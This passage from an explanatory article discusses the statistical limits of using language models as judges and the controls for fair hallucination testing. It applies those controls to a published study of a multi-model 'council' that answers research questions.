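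The reason is easiest to see with an accurate model. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, yet half of the answers it rejects are right. With this judge, each check is as informative as 1.8 ordinary ones. A judge that made its 100 mistakes by accepting all the wrong answers would also be right 90% of the time, but it would accept every answer and save no labels. The more errors a judge shares with the model, the closer it comes to this second case.

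In their experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, using a model as a judge could reduce the number of checked answers needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit is a mathematical result, so it also applies to newer ones.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when checking is easier than answering. A judge with the right document may easily outperform a model that answers from memory. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, it can reduce the number of checks needed by up to a factor of four. In the example of 200 checks, the judge made 22 mistakes against the system's 44 wrong answers, but reduced the number of checks needed by a factor of only about 1.8.

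Methods that make further assumptions can do better than this limit. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, combine 20 to 100 labelled items with 1,000 unlabelled ones and the confidence scores of several models. Their method groups items with similar scores, treats each group as one true class, and uses the labels to identify which class each group represents. On tasks such as predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments, its estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates made from the labels alone.

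That is a very large saving, but it depends on the groups matching the truth. If all the models are confidently wrong about the same items, those items will appear to belong to the wrong class, and a few dozen labels may include none of them. The method is most useful when the models are known to make different errors, but a tester who suspects that they have come to share errors can't assume this.

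### Other controls

Checked answers can still mislead if the comparison is unfair or the checks themselves are unreliable. A tester should also use these controls:

- Checkers should look up each answer before they see what any model said, and shouldn't know which system gave which answer. An error that several models repeat can look convincing. Checkers also need enough time and good sources, since even specialists are unreliable when they judge a claim unaided.
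- The sources should be independent of the models. An official register is better than a web page that a system may have retrieved or a model may have written.
- Both systems should have the same computing budget. If one makes five model calls per question, the other could answer five times and give its most frequent answer.
- The baseline should be the best single model, chosen on a different set of questions.
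- The questions should be new to both systems, and the developers shouldn't have used them to tune either one.
- The results should list right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Otherwise a system that merely declines more questions may seem to have learned something.
- The results should also state how often the new system and the panel or judge give the same wrong answer. The consistency floor can supply a minimum for this figure without labels, but only checks can show how far above it the real figure is.

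Testers should also choose the arrangement of models before they see the results. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) compared single models with several multi-agent arrangements on medical questions. GPT-5.4-mini's rate of factual contradiction fell from 0.042 alone to 0.034 in a hierarchy of agents, and its rate of fabrication fell from 0.110 to 0.096 in a panel. These gains came from different arrangements, but a user has to pick one, so choosing the best arrangement for each measure overstates the gain. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did worse on both measures in every multi-agent arrangement than on their own.

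### Applying the controls to a council of models

Developers who combine several models usually hope that the models will correct one another's mistakes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, the Standard Council, in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer a research question independently, without web access. Grok 4.6 then analyzes the three answers and, in a separate call, writes a final answer based on that analysis.

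The test used 100 tasks from DRACO, a benchmark with a detailed marking scheme for each task. A model judge, DeepSeek Flash, scored the answers. Just over half of the 3,934 marking criteria concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover matters such as breadth and presentation. The score therefore measures overall quality rather than the hallucination rate.

| Compared with the Council (70.98) | Score | Council's lead | 95% interval |
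|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.52 | 0.47 | −0.69 to 1.61 |
| Direct fusion (one Grok call combines the three answers) | 69.12 | 1.87 | 0.33 to 3.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.81 | 6.18 | 4.54 to 7.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.65 | 8.34 | 6.56 to 10.16 |

The comparison is paired, since every system faced the same tasks and the Council worked from the same answers that served as baselines. Wu and colleagues also include the best single model, Claude, which many such studies leave out. Including it changes the conclusion, because the Council clearly beats two of its members, but its lead over Claude is small enough to be chance. Each scored higher than the other on 49 of the 100 tasks. On factual accuracy, the Council earned 0.56 points more credit than Claude.

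The Council used a much larger computing budget than Claude. It generated about 70,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, counting the three original answers, while Claude generated about 24,000. Nobody tested how Claude would perform with three times the budget.

The Council's lead over direct fusion may come from a change in Grok's software. Grok's records show the same version label for all of the Council's answers but a different one for 32 of the direct-fusion answers. Direct fusion was ahead by 1.69 points on the 68 tasks where the labels match, so the Council must have led by about 9.4 points on the other 32, of which it won 29. The labels don't prove that the underlying models differed, but a gain concentrated in those 32 tasks is poor evidence that the extra analysis step helps.

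The judge didn't know which system had written each answer, and it wasn't one of the models that wrote them. It also had the marking scheme, which should make it more reliable than a judge working from memory. But the scores come without human checks, so we can't estimate the judge's errors on each system. A second model judge scored 30 of the tasks. The two judges' scores for the same answer differed by 3.5 points on average, several times the Council's lead over Claude, and they agreed on how the Council and Claude compared on only 60% of those tasks. The tasks also came from an existing benchmark, so some of the material may have been in the models' training data.

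The results don't show abstention separately, and the scoring may penalize it. On a question about insurance for investigative journalists, Grok's analysis ruled out naming the best insurer without comparing the policies' wording. The final answer gave conditional advice and received 1 out of 4 on the criterion that required a firm ranking. If a firm ranking would have been unsupported, the score penalized an improvement in factual caution.

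The results show more about the models' shared omissions than about their shared errors. The Council's answer met 99.1% of the criteria that all three original answers met, 51.1% of those that only one met, and 2.3% of those that none met. Combining the answers seldom added something that all three lacked, and it lost about half of what only one of them had. A false statement that all three models made could have passed into the final answer as easily as a true one, but the marking scheme would catch it only if a criterion covered it.

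A tester could measure this directly with a few hundred checks. They could split the Council's and Claude's answers into claims and set aside those that appear in both, since they add equally to both counts of false claims. Checking a random sample of the remaining claims would show which system makes more false ones. Checking a second sample, taken from the claims shared by all three original answers, would show how often the models made the same false claim.
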